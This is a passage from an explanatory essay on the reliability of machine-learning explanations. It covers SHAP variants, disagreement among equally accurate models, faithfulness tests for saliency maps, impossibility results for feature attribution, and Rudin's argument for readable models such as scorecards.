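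### Two kinds of SHAP

Two teams that both use SHAP may also compute different quantities. SHAP needs the model's output when only some features are known, so the software has to fill in the others. *Interventional* SHAP draws the missing values from the baseline data, regardless of the known ones. *Conditional* SHAP draws values that tend to occur with the known ones. If the only known feature is that a patient is 80, interventional SHAP may fill in "student" as the occupation, whereas conditional SHAP will nearly always fill in "retired".

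Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, compared the two for linear models. The interventional attribution has a simple formula:

φᵢ = βᵢ × (xᵢ − μᵢ)

Here βᵢ is the feature's weight in the model, xᵢ is its value for this patient and μᵢ is its average. A feature that the model doesn't use has a weight of 0, so it always gets 0 credit. Conditional SHAP can give such a feature credit, because it shares credit among correlated features. Chen and colleagues trained a model to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist size, using survey data on 25,535 people. Body mass index was not in the model, but conditional SHAP gave it credit because it is correlated with features that were.

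Conditional SHAP can give credit to a feature the model doesn't use, which can help someone checking for discrimination. A lender may leave out a protected characteristic and still have a model that relies on it indirectly, through correlated features. Conditional SHAP can reveal this, though so can an ordinary check of the correlations. Still, crediting an unused feature sounds like an error, and *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (2019) made an early case for the interventional version instead.

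Chen and colleagues argue that the choice depends on the purpose, and tested each version on a task. In the loan task, they ranked each applicant's features by SHAP value and set them to the average one at a time. The predicted risk of default fell much faster with the interventional ranking. This result was nearly guaranteed, because a feature's interventional SHAP value in a linear model, β(x − μ), is exactly how much the score falls when that feature is set to its average. It still shows that an applicant who wants to change this model's output needs the interventional version.

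The other task used real measurements of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients and a simulated drug response that depended on 40 of them. The model was linear, of a type that tends to use only one gene from each correlated group. Conditional SHAP ranked more of the 40 genes near the top because it assigned importance to genes the model had left out. This suits a biologist deciding which genes to test next, who is interested in the disease rather than the model.

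*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) objects that the conditional version requires a further model of how the features are related, and that the interventional version runs the model on unrealistic inputs, such as the 80-year-old student. For tabular data, Sarpong and Commey recommend using interventional SHAP by default and also discussing the conditional version when features are closely linked. They add that a reported Shapley value is incomplete without the name of the version that produced it.

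### One method, several models

The reasons can also change when the method stays the same but the model changes. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (Thackshanaramana, 2026) tested this on 24 datasets, each with between 4 and 856 features, from fields including medicine, lending and criminal justice. It trained one logistic regression and four models built from decision trees on every dataset, with three random seeds.

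It defines two models as *prediction-equivalent* if they give every case in a dataset the same label, 0 or 1. In practice, it compared the models only on test cases where all five gave the same label, which was 68.3% of cases on average. For each of these cases, it computed every model's SHAP values and compared their order for all ten pairs of models, making 93,510 comparisons in total. It used Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for the same order, 0 for unrelated orders and −1 for opposite orders.

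In 35.4% of them the correlation was below 0.5, which the study counts as substantial disagreement. It was below 0.3 in 18.0%. Two tree-based models had an average correlation of 0.676, compared with 0.415 for a tree-based model and logistic regression. A further comparison included neural networks:

| Pair of models | Average correlation | Share below 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Linear and linear | 0.827 | 6.7% |
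| Tree-based and tree-based | 0.717 | 10.0% |
| Neural and neural | 0.552 | 34.4% |
| Linear and tree-based | 0.525 | 40.1% |
| Neural and tree-based | 0.509 | 48.8% |
| Linear and neural | 0.509 | 46.9% |

The type of model clearly affects the explanations, but it doesn't account for all of the disagreement, because the explanations for two neural networks differed nearly as often as those for a linear model and a tree-based one.

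The explanations often disagreed about the features people care about most. Using census data, the study compared explanations for 200 people who got the same income label from logistic regression and XGBoost, a popular tree-based model. The two models' top three features differed for 99.5% of these people. XGBoost relied mainly on marital status, relationship and occupation, while logistic regression relied mainly on education, sex and age. An auditor looking for sex discrimination would see a warning sign only in the logistic regression list.

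The size of the gap between tree-based and linear models is less certain than the many comparisons make it seem. The study used a fast exact version of SHAP for the trees and a sampling version for logistic regression, and these can treat missing features differently. When it used LIME for both on five datasets, the gap shrank from 0.261 to 0.078. LIME may hide some real differences because it approximates every model with a linear formula, but part of the larger gap could still come from using two versions of SHAP. Logistic regression was also slightly less accurate, averaging 79.2% compared with 81.8% to 82.7% for the other models.

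Thackshanaramana regards a controlled experiment as the central evidence. With the same training and test cases, explanations from XGBoost and logistic regression had a correlation of 0.369, while those from XGBoost models trained with different seeds had a correlation of 1.000. The new seed probably changed nothing, because XGBoost's default settings involve hardly any randomness. If so, the second comparison is between a model and a copy of itself, and it can't show how much ordinary retraining would contribute to differences in explanations.

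### Can models agree on everything but the reasons?

Suppose the true pattern includes an interaction, like the extra 20 points for someone who both smokes and has kidney disease. According to a theorem in the study, tree-based and linear models that make the same predictions will then still differ in their attributions, however much data they learn from.

This claim can't be right as stated, because SHAP uses only a model's outputs. If two models return the same output for every input, they have the same SHAP values with the same baseline, whether they consist of trees or a formula. The theorem's proof uses this fact to show that two tree-based models will converge on the same attributions, but that step doesn't require the models to be tree-based.

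The surgery score provides a counterexample. The hospital flags patients who score at least 50, and the linear formula 5 + 25a + 25b flags exactly the same ones:

| Patient | Original score | Linear score | Flagged by either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither problem | 10 | 5 | No |
| Smoking only | 20 | 30 | No |
| Kidney disease only | 30 | 30 | No |
| Both problems | 60 | 55 | Yes |

The flag depends on an interaction, since neither problem is enough alone. For a patient with both problems, compared with a baseline patient who has neither, SHAP gives each feature ½ under both formulas if it explains the flag, counted as 1 or 0. More data wouldn't create a gap. If SHAP explains the score instead, the attributions are 30 and 20 for the original formula and 25 and 25 for the linear one, because the formulas score patients differently. The proof defines agreement by the labels but then uses the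 formula for a linear model's score.

The disagreements in the 93,510 comparisons can still be real, but they have a simpler explanation. Models that agree on a label may be different functions, and rounding their scores to 0 or 1 hides the difference. The difference can matter later, for example if another hospital flags everyone who scores at least 25. The linear formula would then flag people whose only risk factor is smoking, and the original would not.

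### Two models and a new hospital

Two models can also rely on different features even when their scores match exactly. Suppose that at one hospital two yes-or-no features, a and b, are always equal, and half the patients have both. One team builds a model that outputs 2a, and another builds one that outputs 2b. Both models give the same output for every patient at that hospital, so no test on those patients can tell them apart.

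| | Model 2a | Model 2b |
|---|---|---|
| Output when a = 1 and b = 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Interventional SHAP for a and b | 1 and 0 | 0 and 1 |
| Conditional SHAP for a and b | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
| Output for a new patient with a = 1 and b = 0 | 2 | 0 |

Each model outputs 1 on average and 2 for a patient with both features, so that patient's attributions must sum to 1. For the model 2a, the interventional formula gives a 2 × (1 − 0.5) = 1 and b 0. In conditional SHAP, if either feature is known to be 1, the other must be 1 too, so the first feature considered raises the expected output from 1 to 2 and the second adds nothing. Each feature comes first in half of the orders, so each gets 0.5.

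At a second hospital, where a patient can have a without b, the models give that patient 2 and 0. Conditional SHAP did not reveal this difference because it uses only combinations that occurred at the first hospital, where the models give identical outputs. Interventional SHAP revealed it because it runs each model on combinations such as a = 1 and b = 0. Some combinations that never occur at one hospital are common at another, and a team that plans to move a model should want to know its output for them. Critics object that these inputs are unrealistic, and the team does learn little from a model's output for combinations that occur nowhere, such as a newborn who smokes.

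The interventional attributions don't show which model will work at the second hospital. To judge that, someone has to know what the features represent. If a is cloudiness in the lungs and b is the metal marker that one hospital places on its X-rays, a radiologist will reject the model 2b at once. If a and b are obscure blood markers, only data from patients who have one without the other can show which model will work.

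Explanations can also differ between hospitals when the model is the same. Suppose a and b are unrelated at the second hospital, though half of its patients have each. For a patient with both features, conditional SHAP calculated on that hospital's data would attribute 1 to a and 0 to b under the model 2a, rather than 0.5 to each. Interventional SHAP is affected less, but it still depends on the features' averages. If only 20% of patients had a, the attribution to a would rise from 1 to 1.6. A team that wants to know whether the model itself has changed should therefore use the same baseline data at both hospitals.

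### Is it a defect to have many valid explanations?

There are usually many more than two such models. Researchers call the whole collection the *Rashomon set*, after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same crime. Laberge, Pequignot and colleagues (2021), in *Partial Order in Chaos*, define it as

R(ε) = all models h of a chosen type with L(h) ≤ ε

where L(h) is the model's average error on the data and ε is the largest error the team will accept. Among neural networks in the same set, heatmaps tend to vary more with the starting values than with the order of the training cases, as *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) reports.

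Equally accurate models often also give the same person different predictions. Haghighat, Anahideh and Rudin (2026) say in *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* that this undermines trust in high-stakes decisions. They reduce the disagreement by correcting cases whose recorded answer no good model can reproduce, fixing local biases with held-out data, and adjusting pairs of models where their predictions differ. In their experiments, the models disagreed less and stayed about as accurate. These methods would do little for 2a and 2b, which already agree on every patient in the data.

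*XALIGN* (2026), which describes software for comparing explanations, argues that disagreement between them can give insight into a model. Whether the disagreement is useful depends on what the reader wants to know. An applicant turned down by a bank needs to know the reasons given by the bank's model, so what another model would have relied on doesn't matter, though a notice based on a different explanation method could still list other reasons for the same model. A scientist who wants to know which genes matter, or a hospital choosing between models, learns from the disagreement that the data so far can't settle the question.

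One way to report this is to give the range of each feature's importance over the whole set of models. For the two surgery formulas that fit the first hospital's records equally well, kidney disease would range from 30 to 50 and smoking from 0 to 20. *From Sequential Nodes to GPU Batches* (2026) plots such ranges over a saved pool of near-optimal models and marks the best model on each. In one of its examples, two correlated features substitute for each other, which a list of importances from a single model would not have shown.

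*Doctor Rashomon and the UNIVERSE of Madness* (2025) surveys the alternatives, which include plotting every model as a point in a cloud. The cloud keeps information that separate ranges lose. Any weighted average of 2a and 2b also fits the first hospital's data perfectly, so the attributions of a and b can each be anything from 0 to 1. The separate ranges make it look as if both could be 0 at once, but the two attributions sum to 1 in every one of these models. At least one of a and b therefore matters, though the data can't show which.

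These ranges also depend on which models the team allows. The formula 4a − 2b fits the first hospital just as well, with attributions of 2 and −1, and it outputs 4 for the new patient. Without a limit on the weights, the range would be infinite.

Laberge and colleagues are more cautious and report only what every good model agrees on. In their simulated example, the first two features matter equally, the third matters less and the fourth has no effect. Four of five neural networks with similar errors ranked the second feature above the first, and averaging all five would have repeated that mistake. The fifth network, which had the second-lowest error, ranked the first feature above the second, so they leave the two unranked. They report that both matter more than the third, because all five networks agree, and drop the fourth because the networks disagree about whether its contribution is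 positive or negative.

The full method checks the whole Rashomon set instead of five networks, and for some simpler types of model this check is exact. In data on house prices, the best model lowered its estimate for the cheapest house partly because it had no garage. The sign of that effect differed among other models with almost the same error, so the final explanation omits it. Low building quality and a very small first floor remain as the main reasons. However, raising the limit on error admits more models, and eventually no reason is common to all of them.

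A team may not need the whole set of near-best models to rank features. *SORTeD Rashomon Sets of Sparse Decision Trees* (2025) compared feature rankings from the single best tree, the best 100 trees and about 10,000 near-best trees, using Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical orders and −1 for opposite ones. On data from a bank, the tau with the 10,000-tree ranking was −0.22 for the single best tree and 0.64 for the best 100 trees. On diabetes data, the figures were 0.71 and 0.89.

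Thackshanaramana suggests checking individual cases by averaging the rank correlations between all pairs of available models. A fifth model agreed with the other four 89.2% of the time when their average was above 0.7, but only 34.1% of the time when it was below 0.5. Thackshanaramana chose and tested these cut-offs on the same datasets, so they may work less well elsewhere.

A hospital about to adopt a model may find the range of predictions more useful than the range of reasons. *Equally Good, Yet Different* (2026) describes a dashboard for automated model-building software that shows the top three features across equally accurate models and the range of those models' predictions for each case. If one model predicts 2 for a new patient and another predicts 0, the hospital doesn't need an explanation to know that the old data can't supply the answer.

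A narrow range of attributions is weaker evidence, because models that learn from the same records can share the same fault. In the pneumonia data, asthma patients died less often, so most accurate models would probably give asthma a negative attribution, and a hospital that looked only for disagreement between models would miss the fault.

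## Do explanations report what the model really does?

An explanation can be consistent across repeated runs, methods and models and still be wrong about why a model made its prediction. This is hard to check because nobody has a record of the true reasons for a neural network's predictions. Researchers instead randomise the network to see whether the explanation changes, remove the inputs identified as important, or build models whose reasons they already know.

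### Randomising the network

A network's parameters hold everything it has learned. Replacing them with random numbers makes the network's answers worthless and should completely change any explanation of what it learned. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested this on heatmaps. They randomised Inception v3, a network that names the objects in photographs, in 17 steps from the last layers back to the first, and made new heatmaps after each step.

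Plain gradient maps changed when the network was randomized, and so did maps from Grad-CAM, which makes a coarse map from the last layer that retains position in the image. Guided Backpropagation, which computes a gradient but discards negative values along the way, gave nearly the same map even when the whole network was random. Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the Guided Backpropagation and Grad-CAM maps together, also hardly changed. An engineer using either of these last two methods could not have distinguished a trained network from a random one.

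Integrated Gradients gave a more confusing result. In its map for a photograph of a bird, the outline stayed visible after several steps, but the signs of the attributions were scrambled, and their rank correlation with the original map fell to about zero almost immediately. The outline survives because the method multiplies its gradients by each pixel's difference from the reference image. If the reference is black, every black pixel gets zero whatever the network does, so a pale object on a black background will always show up.

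Some of the maps also looked much like the output of an edge detector, a program that marks sharp changes in brightness without using a trained model. The edges in a photograph often belong to the object the network names, so a map of edges can look like a sensible explanation.

In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of the training images and trained networks until they had memorised more than 95% of the shuffled labels. On new images, these networks did no better than guessing. Guided Backpropagation still highlighted most of a handwritten digit, and the researchers thought an analyst could mistake the Integrated Gradients maps for legitimate ones.

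A method that fails these tests can't help anyone debug a model, since its output hardly depends on the model. But passing doesn't show that an explanation is accurate. A method that used the parameters only to generate random numbers would also pass, because its output would change completely whenever the parameters were randomised. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) presents an image model with built-in heatmaps and finds that they change when the model's parameters are randomised. The paper takes this to suggest that the highlighted regions are what the model sees, but the result shows only that the heatmaps depend on the parameters.

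How researchers randomise the network can matter too. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) repeated the test and found that every method that leaves the gradients unmodified responded to random parameters. It adds that randomising may make the network less smooth and its gradients noisier, so part of the change in a map may be noise.

### Removing what the explanation calls important

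If an explanation correctly identifies the pixels a network relies on, removing them should reduce the network's accuracy more than removing others. The simplest version of this test greys out the top-ranked pixels and measures how far accuracy falls. But a photograph full of grey dots is unlike anything in the training data, so accuracy may fall even if the missing pixels didn't matter.

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) measured this problem in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. Their network named the objects in 76.7% of ordinary test photographs, but only 0.5% when a random 90% of the pixels were replaced with the average colour. New networks trained on photographs altered in the same way reached 63.5%. More than four-fifths of the original drop therefore came from the first network's unfamiliarity with altered images, rather than from lost information.

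The remove and retrain test removes the top-ranked pixels from both the training and the test images, then trains new networks from scratch. If the ranking is good, the new networks should be much less accurate. The researchers applied the test to 18 ways of ranking pixels on three large image collections, training five networks for each ranking and each level of removal.

Plain gradients, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backpropagation all did worse than a random ranking at every level of removal, and no better than an edge detector. Squaring their attributions, so that strongly negative pixels also rank as important, made these three methods slightly better than random. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad did far better. Both make 15 maps from noisy copies of an image, then SmoothGrad-Squared averages the squares of the maps and VarGrad takes their variance. Ordinary SmoothGrad, which averages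 the maps without squaring them, did worse than random.

These results are hard to interpret because the test measures the accuracy of retrained networks, not the network that the method explained. In the earlier hospital example, every kidney patient smokes and nobody else does, and the surgery formula, 10 + 50a, uses only kidney disease. An explanation that attributes the prediction entirely to kidney disease is perfectly faithful. But if we remove kidney disease and retrain, the new model will use smoking instead and be just as accurate, so the explanation fails the test. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that redundant inputs can hide a drop in accuracy until all of them are removed, which is one reason they test several levels of removal.

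A map can also score well on the test because of its shape. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (Song, Cha and Seo, 2023, revised 2026) compared two ways of removing half the pixels from bird photographs without using a model to choose them. Retrained networks still identified 71% of the birds when the removed pixels were scattered at random, but only 28% when they formed a single random rectangle. Scattered pixels have neighbours that carry nearly the same information, whereas a rectangle can remove the whole bird.

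They then blurred the heatmaps from several methods. Blurring uses only the map, so it cannot add information about the model, but it still improved the average score in 76 of 81 comparisons. Another filter, which makes maps blockier, improved it in 74. A newer version of the test, called ROAD, had the same weakness. Hooker and colleagues had noticed that their two best methods tended to remove whole objects, so the shape of the maps may explain some of those methods' success, though it is unlikely to explain all of it.

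In a two-feature example from Song and colleagues, the right answer always equals the first feature and the second is irrelevant. A map that always points to the first feature gets the best possible score, because removing that feature destroys all the useful information. It gets this score even if the model relies on the second feature, so a high score doesn't show that the explanation is faithful. Remove and retrain measures where the data hold information about the answer, which matches what the model uses only if the model has found that information and has no equally good substitute.

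### Models whose reasons are known

Researchers can avoid some of this uncertainty by designing the task so that only one thing in the image can determine the answer. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used images containing two objects, such as a digit and a geometric shape. One network learned to name the digit and another the shape. A faithful heatmap of the same image should highlight the digit for the first network and the shape for the second.

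Plain gradients passed this test, and so did Guided Backpropagation, which had failed the original randomisation test in 2018. *Revisiting Sanity Checks* concludes that the original test's result depends on the images. When a picture contains a single object, a map of that object looks right for almost any network, but when it contains two, the map has to highlight one over the other.

*Towards useful interpretability for medical imaging*, an Oxford thesis (Nicolson, 2024), tested explanations based on concepts. Nicolson generated images of coloured and patterned shapes, controlling how often red and triangles appeared together. As the two became more closely associated, TCAV's internal direction for "red" became more like its direction for "triangle". A user who tests whether a network relies on redness could therefore get a positive result even if the network relies on triangles instead.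 In a hospital, the same could happen with a disease and the tube used to treat it.

These are the most direct tests of faithfulness, but they have limits too. We can know that the digit determines the answer without knowing which strokes the network uses, so the test can detect a heatmap that highlights the wrong object but not one that highlights the wrong part of the right object. Tests with planted shortcuts have the same limit. A method that works on coloured triangles also may not work on X-rays, where nobody can list all the patterns a network might have learned.

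### Heatmaps compared with radiologists

Medical studies often compare heatmaps with experts' markings. *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (Saporta, Gui and colleagues, 2021; journal version October 2022) tested seven heatmap methods on ten findings, such as fluid around the lungs. Two radiologists outlined each finding to set the standard. Other radiologists outlined the same findings separately to show how closely experts agree.

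The researchers used the Jaccard score to measure overlap between outlines, and counted how often the heatmap's strongest point fell inside the standard outline. They included only X-rays where the networks had correctly detected the finding. Grad-CAM generally did best of the seven methods, but according to the July 2022 preprint, its overlap was 26.6% worse than the radiologists' on average, and its strongest point fell inside the standard outline 29.4% less often than the single point the radiologists chose. For lung lesions, which are often small, its overlap was 76% worse. For consolidation, where fluid or other material fills part of the lung, its overlap was 56% better than that of the second group of radiologists.

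This is a test of plausibility. Whether a heatmap matches the experts depends on the network as well as on the method:

| The network relies on | The heatmap highlights | Matches the radiologists? | Faithful? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The lesion | The lesion | Yes | Yes |
| The lesion | The metal marker | No | No |
| The metal marker | The lesion | Yes | No |
| The metal marker | The metal marker | No | Yes |

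In the third case the heatmap scores perfectly because it hides a dangerous shortcut, and in the last it scores lower because it reveals one. Saporta and colleagues say they can't tell whether a poor match is due to the network or the heatmap method. For example, the networks detected tubes, pacemakers and other devices very well, with an AUC of 0.969, but Grad-CAM's strongest point was on the device only 36% of the time. The networks may have recognised these patients by something else, or the heatmap may be too coarse to follow a thin tube.

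The study still matters to a doctor who plans to use heatmaps to find lesions, because a heatmap that matches the experts' outlines poorly fails at that task, whatever the cause. Researchers still use the same measure. For example, *MedicalPatchNet*, which describes an X-ray model designed to be explainable patch by patch, counts how often the heatmap's strongest point falls inside the experts' outline.

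### Recent benchmarks

Because the available tests are imperfect, researchers have tried using many at once. Elangovan and Ting report that the LATEC benchmark (2024) scored 17 explanation methods on 20 measures, in 7,560 combinations, and that the measures conflicted too much for the rankings to be reliable. They also cite a comparison of eight methods whose ranking changed with the network, the dataset and how the methods were evaluated. The Quantus software toolkit offers more than 35 measures, and its results depend heavily on which one the user picks and how they set it up.

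In a 2026 survey, Sarpong and Commey note that studies using the same benchmarks have reached incompatible conclusions about which method is most faithful. Even if one method consistently scored best, the blurring results show that its score might come from the benchmark rather than from its faithfulness. A company could also report only the measure on which its preferred method does best. A hospital that reads "our explanations are faithful" in a brochure should ask which test the company used and what result would have counted as a failure.

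### What an attribution cannot reveal

Better benchmarks would not remove every problem, because some attributions lack the information that people try to get from them. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau et al., 2024) proves this for methods that are *complete* and *linear*, such as SHAP and Integrated Gradients. A method is complete if its attributions sum to the change in output from the baseline, and linear if its attributions for a sum of two models are the sums of those for each. These are two of Shapley's four conditions.

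A model with one input is enough to show the difficulty. Completeness then requires

φ = f(x) − f(baseline)

so the attribution depends on the output at two points and on nothing in between or nearby. Suppose three invented models predict a patient's risk score from the dose of a drug. The patient takes a dose of 2, and the baseline is a dose of 0.

| Dose | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
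| 0 (baseline) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| 2 (the patient) | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 3 | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| **Attribution to the dose** | **4** | **4** | **4** |
| **Effect of a slightly higher dose** | **Score rises** | **No change** | **Score falls** |

SHAP and Integrated Gradients both attribute 4 points to the dose in all three models. This is how much higher the patient's score is than it would be with no drug. But a doctor who reads "the dose adds 4 points" may conclude that a slightly lower dose would reduce the score. It would in model A, but it would leave the score unchanged in model B and raise it in model C.

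With many inputs, completeness fixes only the sum of the attributions, and linearity extends the argument to individual features. The theorem also requires a class of models that can vary freely away from the case being explained, as models B and C do. Neural networks easily meet this condition. If someone uses the attribution to guess whether the output is rising, their chance of being right when it is rising plus their chance of being right when it isn't is at most 1 in the worst case, whatever rule they use. A coin flip also scores 1 (½ + ½). So does the rule "a positive attribution means rising", which is always right about model A and always wrong about B and C.

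The theorem is narrower than Sarpong and Commey's summary, which covers every attribution method. It doesn't cover plain gradients, which aren't complete and can distinguish the three models by their slopes of 2, 0 and −2. It also doesn't apply if the model is known to be linear, because then the attribution and the patient's distance from the baseline together reveal the slope. For the methods it does cover, it shows only that they do no better than guessing in some cases.

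How often the problem arises in practice is a separate question, though Bilodeau and colleagues note that explanation methods have already failed in many cases. They recommend defining the exact question and then running the model repeatedly to answer it. Here that takes two extra runs per model, at doses of 1.9 and 2.1. Model A gives 3.8 and 4.2, model B gives 4 both times, and model C gives 4.2 and 3.8.

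Explanations that give each feature one number can fail even on very simple models. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that they cannot represent some simple functions with just one group of correlated features, and calls this a bleaker result than that of Bilodeau and colleagues. The surgery score shows a similar limit. For a patient with both problems, removing kidney disease lowers the score by 40, removing smoking lowers it by 30, and removing both lowers it by 50. No two numbers can match all three drops, because 40 and 30 add up to 70, not 50.

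*Sum-of-Parts* proposes scoring groups of features as well as single features. If kidney disease gets 20, smoking gets 10 and the pair gets another 20, the scores give the correct effect of every removal. Removing kidney disease, for example, takes away its own 20 points and the pair's 20. This makes the explanation longer. Ten features already form 45 pairs, so the software has to select a few groups.

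In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) proved, using the proof checker Lean, that no ranking of features can be faithful, stable and complete when features are collinear, meaning that one closely tracks another. Here "complete" means that the ranking orders every pair of features, and doesn't refer to the sum of the attributions. Models 2a and 2b, for example, fit the first hospital's data equally well, but a faithful ranking puts a first for one model and b first for the other, so it changes if retraining switches between them. A ranking that never changes must be wrong about one of the models, unless it leaves open which feature comes first. Caraker and colleagues recommend averaging SHAP values over many models. This makes the ranking steadier, but, as with the two surgery formulas, the average may not be faithful to the model in use.

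### How defenders reply

Many defenders of explanations accept these results but reject the conclusion that attributions are useless. They first reply that people should choose the method to fit the question. Someone who asks why a patient scores higher than average needs SHAP with an average baseline, and someone who asks about a small change in dose needs a gradient. Elangovan and Ting answer that no agreed criteria exist for matching a method to a network and a clinical task, and that Grad-CAM is popular in medical imaging largely out of habit. The defenders' reply is strongest when the question is precise, but then people can often answer the question directly by running the model, as with the two extra doses.

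Attributions can still save work when there are too many combinations of inputs to test directly. A model with 1,000 inputs has 499,500 pairs, and testing every pair on every patient would be impractical. An attribution can supply a shortlist, which someone then tests by changing those inputs and measuring the effect on the model's output. The researchers who swapped the metal markers between COVID-19 X-rays did this, and the large change in the odds was much better evidence that the marker mattered than the heatmap that had suggested it. However, the swap did not rule out other influences, and an edited image may be unlike any real one. The owner of a model can also make its explanations look harmless, so an outside auditor needs to be able to run such tests on the model itself.

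Orgad and colleagues add that even partial insight into a model can rule out hypotheses and guide repairs. In a 2017 study they cite, researchers ranked training examples by their influence on a model, used the ranking to find wrong labels, and made the model more accurate. Nicolson similarly proposes measuring how useful a method is for a stated purpose, because measuring how well it explains a model may be impossible. A useful method isn't necessarily faithful to the model, but that may not matter to an engineer looking for wrong labels, who can check each one by hand.

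An explanation used in this way doesn't have to be right very often to be useful. If one suspicion in five is correct and each takes ten minutes to test, an engineer finds a real fault about every 50 minutes. But counting the faults found this way doesn't show how many the explanations missed.

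## Are models simple enough to read easier to reproduce and to trust?

If people can read a model, a team doesn't need to test whether a separate explanation matches it. Rudin (2018) argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that, for this reason, courts, hospitals and lenders should use readable models instead of explaining opaque ones afterwards.

### Rudin's argument

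An explanation that matched an opaque model on every input could replace the model. Any simpler explanation must be wrong about the model on some inputs. If it agrees with the model for 90% of defendants, it is wrong for the other 10%, and a judge can't tell which group a given defendant is in.

An explanation can also match a model's predictions without describing how the model makes them. Journalists at ProPublica fitted a linear formula that included race to the scores from the court tool COMPAS, and concluded that the scores depended on race. Rudin replies that age and criminal history are correlated with race, so a formula that uses race can approximate the scores of a tool that doesn't. Even if COMPAS doesn't use race, its effects could still be unfair.

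With a readable model, the rule on the page is what produces the output, so it can't be unfaithful. Rudin gives an example that a program called CORELS found in records from Broward County, Florida. It predicts that a person will be arrested within two years if they are

- male and aged 18 to 20,
- aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, or
- of any age with more than three prior offences.

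On the Broward data, these rules had true and false positive rates similar to those of COMPAS, which needs more than 130 entries. If staff mistype 1% of entries, about 73% of COMPAS forms will contain an error, compared with 3% of forms that record only age, sex and prior offences. A judge can also see that the rules don't include the seriousness of the current charge, and can allow for it separately. COMPAS doesn't include it either, but Rudin suspects that many judges don't know this.

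Rudin also argues that readable models are not necessarily less accurate. When the data are a table with meaningful columns, many models usually fit about equally well, and a large set of good models probably includes a simple one. Being able to read a model can help improve its accuracy. When Rudin's team predicted failures in New York's electrical grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1%. Understanding the results helped the team find errors in the data, and fixing those errors helped more than changing the algorithm. Rudin concedes that readable models often take more computing time and expert work to build.

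### How much of each model people can read

A scorecard adds up whole-number points and converts the total into a risk estimate. Doctors have used scorecards for decades, and programs can now choose the points. Rudin cites research suggesting that people can keep about seven things in mind at once, so a reader can take in a short scorecard as a whole but has to check a long one line by line.

Additive models, such as the readable pneumonia model, use curves instead of fixed points. The leading version is the explainable boosting machine (EBM), which builds each curve from many small decision trees. *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* (2025) notes that EBMs give an exact breakdown of every prediction. But a doctor can't combine fifty curves in their head. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) calls additive models highly interpretable only if they are "adequately simple",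 and finds them harder to read when they have to choose among several diagnoses.

Prototype models make image classification partly readable. During training, the network picks out typical parts of the training photographs, such as the head and throat of a clay-coloured sparrow. It then compares parts of a new photograph with these prototypes and identifies the bird from the weighted sum of the similarities. People can follow that sum, but they can't read how the neural network computes the similarities. A viewer who sees two heads matched may assume the network compared their shapes when it actually compared the lighting.

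### What another hospital can recompute

Suppose a hospital publishes this invented scorecard for complications after surgery:

| Item | Points |
|---|---|
| Aged 70 or over | 2 |
| Kidney disease | 2 |
| Smoker | 1 |
| Emergency operation | 3 |

| Total | 0–1 | 2–3 | 4–5 | 6–8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk | 2% | 6% | 15% | 35% |

A 74-year-old smoker with kidney disease who is having a planned operation scores 5, which means a 15% risk. A nurse in any country can work out the same result by hand, and can see that quitting smoking would leave the patient in the same risk band, while an emergency operation would raise the risk to 35%. The calculation doesn't require a random seed or a choice of baseline, so the two hospitals only have to agree on definitions, such as whether someone who quit last month is a smoker.

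The page doesn't show whether 15% is right for the second hospital's patients. Suppose that hospital looks up 400 past patients who scored 4 or 5 and finds that 24 (6%) had complications. If the true risk is 40% of the printed figure in every band, the card still ranks patients correctly, and the hospital only needs to print a new row of risks. But if its kidney patients routinely get a treatment that removes their extra risk, the 2 points for kidney disease will rank them above patients at higher risk, and new risk figures won't fix the order. The hospital has to change the points, which takes data on its own patients.

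The card also lets others reproduce only the finished model. Retraining on other records might give different points, and Gan and colleagues found that simple models do not always give the most stable feature rankings. Rudin accepts that models can change in this way, but sees an advantage in having several good ones, since experts can pick the one that makes most sense to them.

### How much accuracy readable models lose

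Recent comparisons on tabular data mostly support Rudin, especially for additive models. *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and colleagues, 2026) compared ten models at identifying which of 442,067 people in a 2022 American health survey had had a heart attack. An EBM and XGBoost both had an AUC of 0.843. The best model, a large neural network pretrained for tables, reached 0.844, and plain logistic regression reached 0.841. The EBM scored 88,413 people in a tenth of a second, while the neural network took about 19 minutes.

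The choice of features mattered far more. Every model scored about 0.89 when a previous diagnosis of heart disease and a chest scan were added as features. Both often follow a heart attack, so they leak the outcome the models are meant to predict. The readable models gained as much from this leak as the opaque ones.

*Complexity-Budgeted, Interaction-Aware Interpretable Model for Tabular Data* (2026) reports similar results across 40 datasets. EBMs had an average AUC of 0.919, compared with 0.917 for both XGBoost and a similar tree-based model. Two readable models that were more compact than the EBMs averaged 0.911 and 0.905. The lower AUC in these results comes from making a model compact, since the EBMs are also readable and did no worse than XGBoost.

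Readable models also differ from one another in accuracy and training time. Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, tested 16 readable methods on 216 datasets. EBMs did best overall. Single decision trees and linear formulas were clearly worse at predicting quantities, but most methods were hard to tell apart on yes-or-no predictions. A program that searches for the smallest accurate tree took about 100 times as long to train as an ordinary tree program, which supports Rudin's concession about computation. The study included no opaque models, so it can't show how much accuracy is lost by choosing a readable one.

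### Do they hold up elsewhere?

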